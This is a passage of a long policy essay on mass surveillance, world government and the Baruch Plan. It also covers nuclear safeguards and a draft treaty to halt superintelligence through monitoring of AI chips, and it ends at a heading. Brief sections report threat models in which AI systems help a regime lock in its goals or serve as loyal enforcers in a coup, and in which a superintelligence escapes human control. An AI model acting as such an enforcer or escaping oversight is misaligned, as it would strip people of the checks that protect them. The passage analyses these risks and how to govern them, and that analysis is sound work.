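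Turnkey totalitarianism is the same problem on the scale of a country or the world. Bostrom illustrates it with a warning from Julian Sanchez, a fellow at the libertarian Cato Institute. In a 2013 reply to two scholars who had defended the NSA's bulk collection of phone records, Sanchez imagined compulsory cameras in people's homes that the authorities could switch on only with a warrant. He warned that officials might respect the law for many years, but the system would be "difficult to dismantle". It would also be too powerful a tool if it passed to people who turned it against the public through panic, malice or a misguided confidence in their own secret judgment of the public good. Salon's *Turnkey totalitarianism* (2013) called his post the most cogent analysis of the controversy its writer had read.

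A government's good record is only limited comfort. If one election in fifty brings to power someone who would abuse the surveillance system, a country that votes every four years has about a 40 per cent chance of electing such a person within a century. A system that guards against every future invention has to stay in operation indefinitely, so its safeguards would probably have to withstand such a ruler eventually.

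Democracies already run a similar risk by keeping armies, and many have done so for generations without a coup, partly because their soldiers would refuse to fire on a crowd. But a program that classifies video will apply a new instruction to everybody at once, unless its makers have built in limits that a ruler cannot remove.

Bostrom also mentions harms that could occur without a tyrant. An intolerant majority could leave unpopular people nowhere to hide, and citizens might speak more cautiously because everything is recorded. Even a system that worked as intended might lead other governments to copy it without the safeguards.

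### Dividing the key

Bostrom's main technical answer is to require several independent parties to give permission before the system operates. Each official would see only the information she legitimately needed. This approach is called structured transparency, and *Beyond Privacy Trade-offs with Structured Transparency* (Trask, Bluemke and colleagues, 2020) explains how it could work. One of its simplest examples is a bomb-sniffing dog, whose handler learns whether a bag is safe and nothing else about its contents.

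A surveillance video reveals far more than its users need. An investigator who wants to know whether a suspect stood on a certain corner also sees everyone who walked past, and if she has a copy she can use it for other purposes. Appointing someone to supervise her only creates another person who has seen the video. Trask and colleagues divide the task of avoiding these problems into five parts:

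- **Input privacy:** people can process information without reading it, as a postal worker carries a sealed letter.
- **Output privacy:** the recipient of a result cannot work backwards from it to discover other facts.
- **Input verification:** the recipient can check that the information comes from a trusted source, as a signature shows who wrote a letter.
- **Output verification:** an outsider can check that the people processing the information followed the agreed procedure.
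- **Flow governance:** everyone with a legitimate interest has a guarantee that nobody will change the agreed use, much as a deposit box with several locks stays shut until every keyholder agrees.

Secure multi-party computation, a set of cryptographic methods, can provide several of these at once. Suppose the law forbids buying more than 10 kilograms of a dangerous chemical, and a customer buys 7 kilograms from one supplier and 5 from another. Neither supplier can tell that the customer has broken the law. Each supplier splits its figure into three random-looking numbers that add up to it when only the last two digits of any total are kept. The first might split 7 into 42, 81 and 84, which add up to 207, and the other might split 5 into 60, 13 and 32, which add up to 105.

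A court, the police and a privacy commissioner each receive one number from each supplier. Even two of these offices together cannot work out what the customer bought. Each office adds its two numbers, and the three sums are 2, 94 and 16. When all three offices combine their sums, they get 112, which counts as 12, so they know that the customer is over the limit of 10. By exchanging more messages, they could learn only that the total exceeds 10, without seeing the total. If the court refuses to take part, nobody learns anything.

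Related methods could let an auditor confirm that every police search matched a warrant without seeing whom the police had searched for. This would allow oversight of the police without giving the auditor private information to misuse.

Trask and colleagues noted in 2020 that homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer work on data it cannot read, requires heavy computation even for fairly simple tasks, while secure multi-party computation requires a great many messages. Interpreting video from 8 billion cameras is much harder than adding two numbers, so a Panopticon that relied on these methods would probably cost far more than $140 per person. Differential privacy, another tool they discuss, adds random noise to statistics so that no individual's data noticeably affects the result. This suits a health agency tracking an epidemic, but it is much less useful to police looking for one person.

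### Who can change the rules

Nielsen asks whether designers could create "provably beneficial surveillance", a system that suppresses catastrophic risks and guarantees people liberties at least as good as those they have now. By "provable" he means mathematical proofs where possible and very strong practical safeguards elsewhere. He doesn't offer a design, and he thinks people should be extremely hesitant to accept a regime like Bostrom's. But he is encouraged by how little governments have tried. They have usually built surveillance systems with little outside oversight, rarely divided the work among people with different motives, and faced no effective competition.

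Nielsen is also surprised by how little harm Apple, Google, Microsoft and the NSA seem to have done to individuals. Apple knows far more about him, he writes, than the Stasi, East Germany's secret police, knew about the typical citizen. But Apple cannot imprison its customers, and they can buy a different phone, whereas people could not exchange a compulsory tag for a competitor's. Nielsen thinks surveillance naturally tends towards monopoly, which makes competition hard to arrange, though several rival organizations could audit the same system.

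Neither proposal can guarantee much once the authority in charge can rewrite the rules. Suppose five officials hold keys, and the system runs a search only if all five consent. If each would refuse an abusive request nine times out of ten, and they decide independently, only 1 such request in 100,000 succeeds. But if a president replaces all five with loyal supporters, every request succeeds, even though the cryptography still works perfectly. Trask and colleagues recognize this limit. They call their tools "morally agnostic" and say people must always ask for whom an ideal flow of information is ideal.

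The software's targets can change too. Bostrom's argument supports suppressing only acts that a very large majority strongly condemns. But officials who can train a program to recognize someone assembling a bomb can also train it to recognize someone printing leaflets.

In *Surveillance and the Tyrant Test*, the legal scholar Andrew Guthrie Ferguson (2022) proposes that lawmakers assume officials will abuse any surveillance power and design the limits accordingly. He wants rights that individuals can enforce, and overlapping community institutions with real authority. A determined ruler might abolish these protections too, but the same is true of courts and elections, which have often held out for a long time.

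Designers could instead try to fix the rules permanently so that no later government could extend the system, but then no later government could correct it either, which would violate Popper's requirement that people be able to undo their mistakes. It would be better to make the system easy to shrink and hard to enlarge. Any one keyholder could switch it off, while a new use would require all of them to agree. Some American towns control their number-plate cameras in this way, and at least ten local governments moved to restrict or drop one company's cameras in 2026, Crow's Nest reports. But a system that one objector can switch off gives poor protection against a germ that could kill billions. If governments had only hours to respond, even collecting five signatures might take too long.

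The bomb-sniffing dog suggests a more durable limit, building devices that can detect only a specific danger. A ruler can find new uses for a camera, but he can't use a radiation detector to search for banned pamphlets. Laboratories can screen orders for synthetic DNA without filming their customers, and governments can watch objects instead of people, as proposals to track AI chips would do. These limits hold whoever is in power. However, each device works only against dangers that somebody has already identified, and Bostrom imagined the Panopticon as a defense against unidentified ones.

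## World government as a protection and as a danger

A government can watch its own citizens closely and still fail to protect them from a weapon built in a country that keeps inspectors out. In 1946 the United States, then the only country with atomic bombs, proposed that an international authority take over the dangerous parts of the nuclear industry worldwide. Under the proposal, no country could veto the punishment of violators.

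### The Baruch Plan

Bernard Baruch, a financier who had served American presidents since the First World War, presented the Baruch Plan to the new United Nations Atomic Energy Commission on 14 June 1946. He told the delegates that they had to choose "between the quick and the dead", using "quick" in its old sense of "living" (Atomic Archive, *The Baruch Plan*, 1946). The Carnegie Endowment's *The Quick and the Dead* (2005) calls the plan revolutionary, and it went much further than a ban on bombs.

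The Baruch Plan's central idea came from the Acheson–Lilienthal report, an American government study that the physicist Robert Oppenheimer had largely inspired. HistoryCentral's *Baruch Plan For Atomic Controls Announced* quotes the report as seeing "no prospect for security against atomic warfare" in a treaty that relied only on inspection and similar police methods. Plants that make fuel for power stations can also make material for bombs, so inspectors at a nationally owned plant have to work out what its owners are secretly doing with a legal product. If nations may not run such plants, the inspectors' job is much easier, because any plant operating without the authority's permission would be, in Baruch's words, an "unambiguous danger signal".

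Baruch's International Atomic Development Authority would therefore own or manage every dangerous nuclear activity and control the world's uranium and thorium. It alone could do research on atomic explosives, because its staff would need to know more than any secret bomb-maker they were trying to catch. Nations could still get licences for safer work, such as making radioactive tracers. The authority would also spread its plants and stockpiles around the world, making it hard for one country to seize them all.

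Baruch added the penalties. The Acheson–Lilienthal report had left out enforcement to avoid suggesting mistrust of the Soviet Union, according to a history by OSTI, the US Energy Department's scientific information office. Baruch insisted on swift and certain punishment, and he wanted the five permanent members of the Security Council to give up their veto in such cases, warning that "to delay may be to die". He estimated that a country which seized one of the authority's plants could build a bomb within twelve months, or sooner if it had prepared in secret.

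These powers were large but narrow, and Baruch promised as little interference as possible in national economies. He hoped, however, that the authority would lead to control of other weapons too. A country that gave up its best weapon, he said, would also want protection from germs and gas, and perhaps from war itself. Uranium comes from a limited number of mines, so an authority could control it with narrow powers. But preventing every war would require power over armies, borders and probably much else.

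The philosopher Bertrand Russell argued in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in October 1946 that only an international government with a monopoly of serious armed force could permanently prevent great wars. He thought a ban on atomic bombs was too weak because people would still know how to make them. In a 1955 manifesto, he and Albert Einstein warned that both sides in a major war would ignore such a ban and start making the weapons. The international government therefore had to be stronger than any country, so that it could stop war itself. Russell wanted it to own the only atomic bombs, the only air force and the only battleships, and to mix nationalities within its units so that no country could take them over.

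Russell expected the Soviet Union to refuse, so he proposed that the United States and its allies form the government without it and then press it to join, even at the risk of war, while the Americans still had the only bombs. Hobbes attributed similar reasoning to people without a common power, who strike first because waiting is more dangerous. In 1951 Russell predicted in *The Atlantic* that, barring something unforeseeable, the century would end in extinction, barbarism or a single world government. None of these happened, because rival states with thousands of warheads deterred one another, with some luck, for longer than he had thought possible. Even Russell did not favor every form of world government, and in October 1945 he had written that he would prefer an atomic war to world rule by a government like the Nazis'.

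### Why the plan failed

Five days after Baruch's speech, the Soviet delegate Andrei Gromyko made a counter-proposal. A telegram from the American ambassador in Moscow, Walter Bedell Smith, quotes its main points, which were a ban on making or using atomic weapons and the destruction of existing ones. The two plans differed mainly over who would take the first risk. Baruch's plan required the Soviet Union to open its territory to inspectors and give up control of its uranium while the Americans still had bombs. The Americans would have to destroy those bombs under Gromyko's plan before anybody had set up a system to detect cheating.

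The Soviet foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, condemned Baruch's plan in October as a device for preserving the American monopoly. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* describes Soviet records showing that he and Stalin took the talks seriously as diplomacy. A scientific adviser had warned Molotov that the Soviet position looked weak because it seemed to oppose verification altogether. Stalin then approved a proposal for permanent international inspection, but within the Security Council system, where he had a veto. In December the commission approved a report containing Baruch's proposals by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The plan then failed because the Soviet Union could veto it in the Security Council.

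Better drafting would probably not have saved it. Stalin had started a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945, and Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would not have given it up. Stalin would not have had to wait long for equality in any case. Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project* recounts that Vannevar Bush and James Conant, two of the American government's leading scientific advisers, had already predicted that the British and American lead would last three or four years at most. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949.

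Another weakness of Baruch's penalties was that a majority of governments could vote to punish a small country and expect to succeed, but voting to punish the Soviet Union would have meant war. To enforce its rules on a superpower, the authority would have needed the kind of army that Russell wanted, and the superpowers would have had to let it acquire one.

### Safeguards without a world authority

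Governments eventually settled for much less. In 1947 the Soviet Union proposed a plan that closely resembled the later Non-Proliferation Treaty, as a former adviser to the French delegation recalled in the International Atomic Energy Agency's magazine, the IAEA Bulletin (1986). The treaty came into force in 1970 and leaves countries in charge of their own nuclear plants. The five countries that had tested bombs before 1967 may keep them for now, though they promise to negotiate disarmament. All other members promise not to acquire any, and they let the agency's inspectors check their nuclear material.

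The inspectors work like auditors. A country declares its material, and they examine the records, measure samples, and put seals and cameras on the stores. For each plant, they take the amount present at the start of a period, add what came in, subtract what went out, and compare the result with the amount there at the end. The agency treats 8 kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough for a bomb. A large plant that extracts plutonium from used fuel may process 8,000 kilograms a year, so a measurement error of 1 per cent comes to 80 kilograms, or ten bombs' worth. Cameras and seals help inspectors detect removals that the measurements would miss, but this sort of difficulty made the Americans of 1946 doubt inspection.

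Inspectors can also miss entire facilities. After the Gulf War of 1991, they discovered that Iraq had run a large secret nuclear programme, some of it at a site they had visited regularly. The International Atomic Energy Agency responded with the Additional Protocol of 1997, which gives inspectors wider access and lets them look for traces of nuclear material at undeclared sites. But countries may decline to sign the protocol. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty itself, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006.

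When the International Atomic Energy Agency finds a breach, it can report the country to the Security Council, whose permanent members still have the veto that Baruch wanted to remove. In practice, enforcement may fall to individual countries with enough air power to attack. In June 2025 the agency's board declared that Iran had broken its obligations. Israel began bombing Iran the next day, the United States later joined in, and Iran then suspended its cooperation with the inspectors.

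Still, only nine countries have nuclear weapons, whereas President Kennedy feared in 1963 that as many as 25 might have them within a decade or so. Alliances and expense explain part of the difference, but the treaty has probably helped, and its members were able to improve it after the failure in Iraq. In half a century, it has failed to stop a few more countries from acquiring nuclear weapons. People have survived that because these weapons take years to build and countries have usually been afraid to use them.

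### The country that refuses

A few failures would matter far more if the weapon were a germ that let one person kill billions. Bostrom argues that no country could then safely stay outside the surveillance system, and that one that refused on privacy grounds would be a "delinquent member of the international community". He compares such a country, even if it were governed admirably in every other way, to a failed state that shelters pirates and terrorists.

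Simple arithmetic supports Bostrom's point about numbers. If each of the United Nations' 193 members has a 99 per cent chance of keeping up adequate controls for a century, and they fail independently, the chance that at least one fails is 86 per cent. If each country's chance is 99.9 per cent, the risk is still about 18 per cent. Voluntary agreement is therefore a poor defence against this kind of danger, and Bostrom concludes that some global institution would have to make the last few countries comply.

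Other countries would have a strong complaint if the germ existed and only surveillance could stop it, but a much weaker one if it were something researchers might discover one day. Bostrom's argument that the system may have to exist before the danger appears tends to make this difference easy to miss. It could lead governments to treat a country as delinquent for protecting privacy when there is no known threat.

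Bostrom writes that, as far as the vulnerable world hypothesis is concerned, it would "theoretically be satisfactory" if one superpower became dominant enough to impose order on everyone else in a dire emergency. He does not insist on a world parliament, or even on a legitimate authority. He says the hypothesis supports only the power to deal with the gravest problems, such as arms races in weapons of mass destruction. Other countries could keep their own schools, taxes and courts. But a superpower that can force Russia or China to accept inspectors can also force them to accept other things, and its rivals might go to war to stop it from becoming that powerful.

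The journalist Robert Wright once asked whether people would rather lose sovereignty over their freezer, which an international inspector might search for anthrax, or over their life. Most people would let the inspector search the freezer. The economist Bryan Caplan quotes this question in "The Totalitarian Threat", his chapter in Bostrom and Ćirković's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008). He calls it best-case thinking because, in his view, it leaves out what happens if the people who send the inspector become tyrants.

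### Why a world tyranny might last

Caplan asks whether the worst regimes of the twentieth century had to be as short-lived as they were. Hitler lost a war that his own generals had been reluctant to start, and without it he might have ruled for life. Stalin and Mao ruled until they died. Their governments were very secure while millions of their subjects starved, and the reforms came later, when conditions were comparatively good. Caplan concludes that these regimes softened because new leaders no longer wanted to sacrifice lives and wealth, not because their people were miserable.

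Caplan thinks the weak point of a totalitarian regime is succession. Nikita Khrushchev released most of Stalin's slave labourers, Deng Xiaoping let Chinese farmers return to something like private farming, and Mikhail Gorbachev's moderate reforms escalated until the Soviet Union collapsed. Caplan thinks such leaders lost faith largely because there was an outside world to compare their own societies with. News leaked in that people elsewhere were richer and happier, and senior officials could see this for themselves when they travelled.

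A regime can try to prevent this by shutting its borders, as North Korea has done, but then it stops learning from other countries and falls behind them. Eventually its neighbours may be able to overthrow it at little risk to themselves. Totalitarian rulers have had to choose between contact, which corrupts their successors, and isolation, which weakens their armies. A world government would not face this choice, because its officials would have no foreign country to envy and it could stagnate for centuries without anyone overtaking it. It could therefore become a permanent tyranny that neither its subjects nor any rival could overturn.

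Bostrom similarly warns that a world government would create a "single point of failure", because a regime captured by a bad ideology or interest group might never permit the experiments that would show people a better way to live. In an essay for the Cato Institute, the legal scholar Ilya Somin argues that a world government could do harm well before it became tyrannical, because nobody could emigrate from it. People who dislike their government can now leave, and the fear of losing them gives rulers a reason to behave. Locke had asked what protects subjects from a ruler who protects them from one another, and in practice many people have protected themselves by crossing a border.

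Caplan also thinks better surveillance would do little to make such a regime last. Stalin's successors kept the country fearful by jailing a few thousand dissidents a year, and the people who ended the system were secret doubters at the top of the party. He worries more about technologies that could expose such doubters or keep them out of power, such as brain scans, genetic screening of officials, and drugs that keep an ageing dictator alive. He wrote this in 2008, before software could analyse everything an official says and writes, so he may have distinguished too sharply between surveillance and mind-reading.

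More recent work treats AI as a possible solution to the succession problem. *AGI and Lock-in* (Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, 2022) argues that a regime could build its goals into advanced AI systems, store many copies, and compare them regularly to correct errors. These systems could then enforce the regime's rules for as long as civilization lasted. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Tom Davidson and colleagues, 2025) points out that tyrants have always depended on soldiers and officials who might refuse an order, and that loyal AI systems could take their place, which would greatly weaken this check on tyranny. Both arguments assume that engineers can make such systems reliably loyal, which they cannot yet do.

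A tyranny of this kind could count as an existential catastrophe even if nobody died, because humanity would permanently lose most of its prospects. 80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism* draws on Toby Ord, who counts unrecoverable dystopias as existential catastrophes. Caplan suggests that an eternity of totalitarian rule might be worse than extinction.

Yet a government without rivals can still fall. The Qin dynasty had conquered every rival Chinese state by 221 BCE. It imposed uniform, very harsh laws, and rebels destroyed it within fifteen years. A world state would contain hundreds of provinces with their own languages and grievances, and any province might try to secede. Caplan's evidence is also thin, as he admits, because the communist governments of Eastern Europe fell together and count as roughly one case. A commenter on his early summary of the argument for Econlib (2005)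 pointed out that a world dictator would have no foreign enemy, the despot's usual excuse for seizing extraordinary powers. However, a looming catastrophe might serve just as well, and unlike a war, it could not end with a surrender.

### Weighing one risk against the other

Caplan estimates a 5 per cent probability that a totalitarian world government will emerge within the next thousand years and last for a thousand years or more. His estimate is 0.1 per cent if the number of independent countries does not fall, and 25 per cent if it falls to one. He describes these figures as guesses meant to make the disagreement clearer. In a post for Econlib (2008), he wrote that he had never lost a night's sleep over the possibility.

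A world authority might reduce the risk of catastrophe and increase the risk of tyranny. On an expected-value calculation, it is worth having only if

Δ*p* × *L* > Δ*q* × *T* + *C*

Δ*p* and *L* mean the same as in the earlier test for safety measures. Δ*q* is the rise in the probability of permanent tyranny, and *T* is the loss from it. Because the danger of tyranny now has its own term, *C* covers only ordinary costs such as inspectors' salaries and clumsy regulation.

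Suppose that over the next thousand years people face a 20 per cent risk of extinction, and that a world government would halve it. Count extinction as a loss of 100 units, and suppose that permanent tyranny is half as bad. The inputs are then as follows:

| Input | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Δ*p*, fall in extinction risk | 10 percentage points | Invented for the example |
| *L*, loss from extinction | 100 | Chosen as the unit of measurement |
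| Δ*q*, rise in tyranny risk | 24.9 percentage points | The gap between two of Caplan's guesses |
| *T*, loss from permanent tyranny | 50 | A moral judgment |
| *C*, ordinary costs | 1 | Invented for the example |

The gain is 0.10 × 100, or 10 units. The loss is 0.249 × 50 + 1, or about 13.5 units, so people should reject the world government. But this answer is sensitive to how bad tyranny is compared with extinction. If tyranny is only 30 per cent as bad, the loss falls to about 8.5 units and people should accept. The gain and loss are equal when tyranny is 36 per cent as bad, and nobody can measure how bad tyranny is to within a few per cent. Anyone who agrees with Caplan that lasting tyranny might be worse than extinction should reject this world government even if it eliminated the whole 20 per cent risk.

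Bostrom's case for stronger governance applies to disasters that kill 15 per cent of humanity, or about 1.2 billion people. Anyone who thinks mainly of people now alive could reasonably accept a great deal of oppression to prevent those deaths. But the survivors of such a disaster could rebuild, while the subjects of a permanent tyranny by definition could not overthrow it. People who care most about the distant future should therefore be more reluctant to risk tyranny to prevent a disaster from which humanity would recover.

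The kind of authority also matters. Caplan's 25 per cent risk of tyranny applies to a world with only one country. An agency that controlled nuclear material, as Baruch proposed, would leave every country in place, with its army, newspapers and borders. It might increase the risk by only a tiny fraction of that, so it could pass the test even if it prevented far fewer catastrophes. A government that could compel every country to watch every citizen would be much closer to the case Caplan feared.

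All this assumes that a world state would reduce the risk of catastrophe. Maxwell Tabarrok, a writer on technological progress, argues that a global surveillance state might increase it. He expects that its rulers would first need to stay in power, so they would want weapons that no rebel could match. They would keep nuclear arms and look for new means of destruction, while suppressing inventions that might weaken their position, including some that could have protected people. If he is right, Δ*p* is negative, and a world state would bring a risk of tyranny with no reduction in the risk of catastrophe to offset it.

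Caplan adds that such rulers might handle emergencies badly because people in totalitarian states are afraid to report bad news, and he notes that Stalin ignored overwhelming evidence that Hitler was about to invade. But he grants that these regimes can mobilize enormous resources against dangers they take seriously. Tabarrok's argument about weapons is less convincing. Rivalry between states produced the hydrogen bomb and tens of thousands of warheads, and a government with no foreign rivals would have less reason to race. Its rulers would also be as vulnerable to a plague as anyone else. Tabarrok is more convincing when he says that governments don't necessarily solve the problems they have the power to solve. Most governments could abolish wasteful farm subsidies but don't, because farmers would notice the loss far more than taxpayers would notice the gain.

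Bostrom's best reply to fears of tyranny is that a careful system built in calm times could forestall a worse one built in a panic. In the example above, suppose there is a 30 per cent chance that governments will otherwise create a world state in a panic, and that half of such states would become permanent tyrannies. The risk of tyranny is then 15 per cent even if nobody acts now, so a world state built in calm times raises it by 10 percentage points instead of nearly 25. With the other inputs unchanged, the loss falls to 6 units and the project passes.

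This reply works only if setting up a world government calmly prevents a panicked attempt later. A disaster could still happen afterward, and frightened officials would already have the cameras, police and legal authority in place. Separate governments starting from nothing would at least need time, and some might refuse. Bostrom's argument therefore assumes that the original safeguards would survive the panic they were designed to avoid.

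### "Peace and safety"

Peter Thiel, the investor who co-founded PayPal and the data-analysis company Palantir, thinks a world state would come to power through fear. He set out this view in interviews in 2024 and a series of private lectures in 2025, expressing it in terms of the Antichrist, the deceiver who, in Christian tradition, will rule shortly before the end of the world.

In a conversation recorded for the Hoover Institution in October 2024, Thiel discussed two early twentieth-century novels, by Vladimir Soloviev and Robert Hugh Benson, in which the Antichrist takes over the world. He admires both but thinks neither explains why people submit, beyond the Antichrist's hypnotic speeches. Thiel thinks the atomic bomb supplied the explanation. In his view, a modern Antichrist would talk constantly about Armageddon and then offer "peace and safety", a phrase from St Paul's first letter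 to the Thessalonians. Thiel has no objection to peace and safety themselves, but he thinks people will give up far more for them when the alternative is the destruction of everything.

The claim that a particular ruler will fulfil a prophecy gives no reason for fear to anyone who does not accept the scripture. The political claim can be separated from the theology, and it is that people who are frightened enough of a catastrophe will accept a world government with nothing outside it and no check on its power. Caplan had made the same political claim in 2008 without appealing to the Bible, when he warned that "overblown doomsday worries" might become the rationale for world government. Thiel also objects to the old slogan "one world or none" because it leaves out the possibility of avoiding both a world state and a catastrophe.

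He then argues that the world state deserves more attention than Armageddon because hardly anyone worries about it. Everybody talks about nuclear war, he says, while mentioning the Antichrist makes people wonder what planet you are from. This shows that people neglect the danger, or perhaps only that they dislike the vocabulary, but it is not evidence of how likely the danger is. And people who avoid the word "Antichrist" have worried about global tyranny at least since Orwell.

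The history of the Baruch Plan is a problem for Thiel's argument. Baruch warned of annihilation, demanded an authority that no country could veto, and promised punishment for those who threatened "the peace and safety". His audience had seen photographs of Hiroshima less than a year before. Yet the plan failed, because governments were more afraid of one another than of the bomb. Decades of nuclear danger have since produced treaties, hotlines and inspectors, but nothing resembling a world state. A greater fear might have a different result, but Thiel would need to explain why it would not drive countries further apart.

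Thiel also misdescribes some of his opponents. Reason's *I Listened to Over 7 Hours of Peter Thiel's Leaked Antichrist Lectures* reports that in the second of the 2025 lectures, he called Bostrom, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky and the climate campaigner Greta Thunberg "legionnaires of the Antichrist" who want a world government to stop science. Yet Bostrom calls a general halt to technology "exceedingly unpromising", and he considers stronger governance partly because it might make further invention safe.

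Critics have also targeted Thiel's own business. The *New York Times* columnist Ross Douthat suggested to him that the Antichrist might find Palantir's surveillance technology useful. Thiel answers in the lectures that the Antichrist of this century is "a Luddite who wants to stop all science". But a ruler who wanted to stop science would have to find the scientists, and Thiel himself says that preventing people from programming AI would require monitoring "every keystroke everywhere". That would be an extreme method, and the recent proposals to restrain superintelligence focus on specialized chips.

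The Harvard legal scholar Adrian Vermeule is less afraid of large governments than Thiel is. In the Hoover interview, the host Peter Robinson summarized Vermeule's view that a government above the level of nations can be good if it follows Christian ethics and leaves each problem to the smallest body able to solve it. Thiel replied that absolute power corrupts absolutely, and that nobody will leave nuclear weapons or the climate to the city of Palo Alto. Thiel is right that some decisions would move to the top, but the others would not all have to move with them. Federal countries such as Switzerland have long kept many decisions local.

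Thiel accepts that some technologies are dangerous, but he thinks a society without growth would become poorer in spirit and more autocratic. He declines to give a "systematic formula" for avoiding both dangers. His most practical suggestion is about trade: countries should send negotiators who do not believe in free trade, because they will fight over the details. An arms treaty negotiated that way would probably resemble the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which any member may leave at three months' notice, as North Korea did.

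## Agreements to slow or halt superintelligence

Several companies are trying to build superintelligence, an AI system far more capable than humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. Some researchers expect such a system to escape human control and perhaps kill everyone, so they want governments to agree to delay it. To enforce a delay, governments would have to watch far fewer people than in Bostrom's Panopticon, because nobody can yet train a leading AI system at home.

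### Why chips are easier to watch than people

To train one of these systems, developers run a program that adjusts billions of numbers inside it, a little at a time, until its answers improve. This takes so many arithmetic steps, called floating-point operations, that developers need thousands of specialized chips. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) lists this need first among the technical reasons for checking computing power.

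Very few companies can make the chips. Nvidia designs the vast majority, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90 per cent of the most advanced ones, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of a machine needed to produce them, according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). Large data centres are also hard to hide because of their size and electricity use. Intelligence agencies could probably find one with 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips.

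Inspectors at a data centre also have a simpler job than police who watch a person and must guess what he intends, because inspectors can check what the chips have been calculating. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* describes one method. Taps on the network cables record what passes between the chips, and the operator commits to the records in advance, so nobody can alter them later without detection. Inspectors then pick some records at random and repeat the calculations on separate machines with no outside connection. If 1 per cent of the records are false and inspectors check 500, they have a 99.3 per cent chance of finding at least one false record.

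Inspectors can sample only the chips they know about, and sampling works best at fixed sites. Harack (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, expects severe political obstacles to detailed rules for mobile devices in sensitive areas, such as weapons that use AI. The main proposals therefore focus on training in data centres.

### A draft treaty to halt training

In November 2025, Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American nonprofit that has warned about superintelligence for two decades, published a draft agreement. They want the United States and China to lead a coalition that eventually includes nearly every country. They note that many experts put the chance of AI causing human extinction at around 10 per cent, a risk they consider unacceptable.

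They define superintelligence as any AI capable of planning and carrying out the destruction of humanity. Nobody can reliably predict what a system will be able to do before training it, so they limit the number of operations instead:

| Type of training | Operations | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| New system | Up to 10²² | No report or approval needed |
| New system | 10²² to 10²⁴ | Advance report, approved methods only, and consent from both American and Chinese inspectors on site |
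| New system | More than 10²⁴ | Banned |
| Further training of an existing system | More than 10²³ | Banned |

These limits are so strict that the agreement would have banned V3, a model the Chinese company DeepSeek released in 2024 and trained with about 3 × 10²⁴ operations. People could keep using existing systems, and a technical body could allow exceptions for purposes such as medicine and self-driving cars. But governments would presume that anyone who exceeded the limits without permission was trying to build superintelligence.

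Within 120 days, countries would have to declare every cluster of chips more powerful than 16 H100s and put it in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect very few private individuals. Running at a realistic but optimistic speed, 16 H100s would take about a week to perform 10²² operations and two years to perform 10²⁴. Someone with a smaller cluster could therefore do modest training unobserved but would need more than two years to reach the banned level.

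Finding clusters this small would be difficult. Scher and colleagues think data centres with 100,000 chips are easy to find and those with 10,000 probably are too. They are unsure about 1,000 and expect clusters of fewer than 100 to be hard to find. Police would have to use sales records, interviews with technicians and reports from informers. Most owners would keep their chips, although some would have to move them to a larger data centre and use them remotely.

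The agreement would also restrict research. Governments would ban or monitor work on better training methods for general-purpose AI, on training spread across many small sites, and on more efficient AI chips. Nobody could fund, teach or publish the banned work. American and Chinese officials would interview researchers who had worked on restricted topics, track their employment, and place auditors in some organizations. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, and that perhaps a few hundred people are critical to the most advanced work. In a footnote, they suggest governments might explore treating a deliberate attempt to build superintelligence as a crime against humanity.

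Under a ban, sceptics could still study existing systems and argue in public that the danger was exaggerated, but they could not build a more capable system to show that it was safe. A mistaken ban would be harder to expose than a mistaken tax, because some of the evidence against the ban would be illegal to produce.

### Inspections, vetoes and air strikes

An Executive Council, initially made up of the United States and China, would govern the agreement. A country could request a "challenge inspection" of a suspicious site, and the host would have to grant access within 24 hours of the council's approval. The council could order up to 20 of these inspections a year in each country.

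However, the council would need consensus to approve an inspection, so China and the United States could each veto inspections on their own territory. Baruch tried to remove this kind of veto in 1946. Scher and colleagues also expect both countries to rely heavily on their own intelligence agencies, and propose protecting whistleblowers and offering them asylum.

No such veto would apply to the use of force. If a government had credible evidence that someone was trying to build superintelligence, it could sabotage their computers, seize their chips or bomb their data centre, even in a country that had never joined the agreement. It would normally have to try sanctions and diplomacy first, and it could not annex territory or use the danger as a pretext for regime change. The council would review the attack afterwards, but China or the United States could block a ruling against itself. Either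 could therefore refuse an inspection at home and still bomb a third country on evidence that nobody else had approved.

A dispute over the number of inspections helped to defeat a more ambitious arms agreement in 1963. President Kennedy and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismometers could not always distinguish a small underground explosion from an earthquake, so the Americans wanted to visit suspicious sites. Khrushchev offered two or three visits a year. He said the American negotiator Arthur Dean had told a Soviet official that two to four would be enough, which Dean denied. The Americans had asked for eight to ten and came down to seven, but Khrushchev suspected that the inspectors would spy and went no higher than three.

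The difference between three and seven inspections a year mattered less for detecting secret nuclear tests than the dispute over it implied. Suppose a country has 100 unexplained tremors a year and one is a secret test. Three visits to randomly chosen sites would have a 3 per cent chance of finding the test, and seven would have a 7 per cent chance. Inspectors need good intelligence about where to look. They would also need it if they had 20 visits a year to search for AI chips in a country with thousands of buildings that could hold a few dozen.

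In August 1963 the two governments and Britain signed a narrower treaty that banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which each side could detect from a distance. Both superpowers continued testing underground for decades. Governments might make a similar bargain about AI by limiting the largest data centres and exempting small clusters. Scher and colleagues mention the treaty as a precedent for working in stages, but a permanent exemption for small clusters would defeat their purpose, since they hold that the creation of superintelligence "cannot be allowed to happen even once".

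The halt is meant to last until AI development is no longer catastrophically dangerous, which could take decades. Governments might require AI safety researchers to build a record of solving safety problems over many years and to agree on methods that would work for superintelligence. The draft sets no fixed test for ending the halt, and the council would need consensus to relax it, so either superpower could keep it in force indefinitely. A country could leave with 12 months' notice, but only after giving up its monitored chips and the equipment for making more. Other members could still attack it if it resumed the halted work.

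### Plan A: a slower route to 2040

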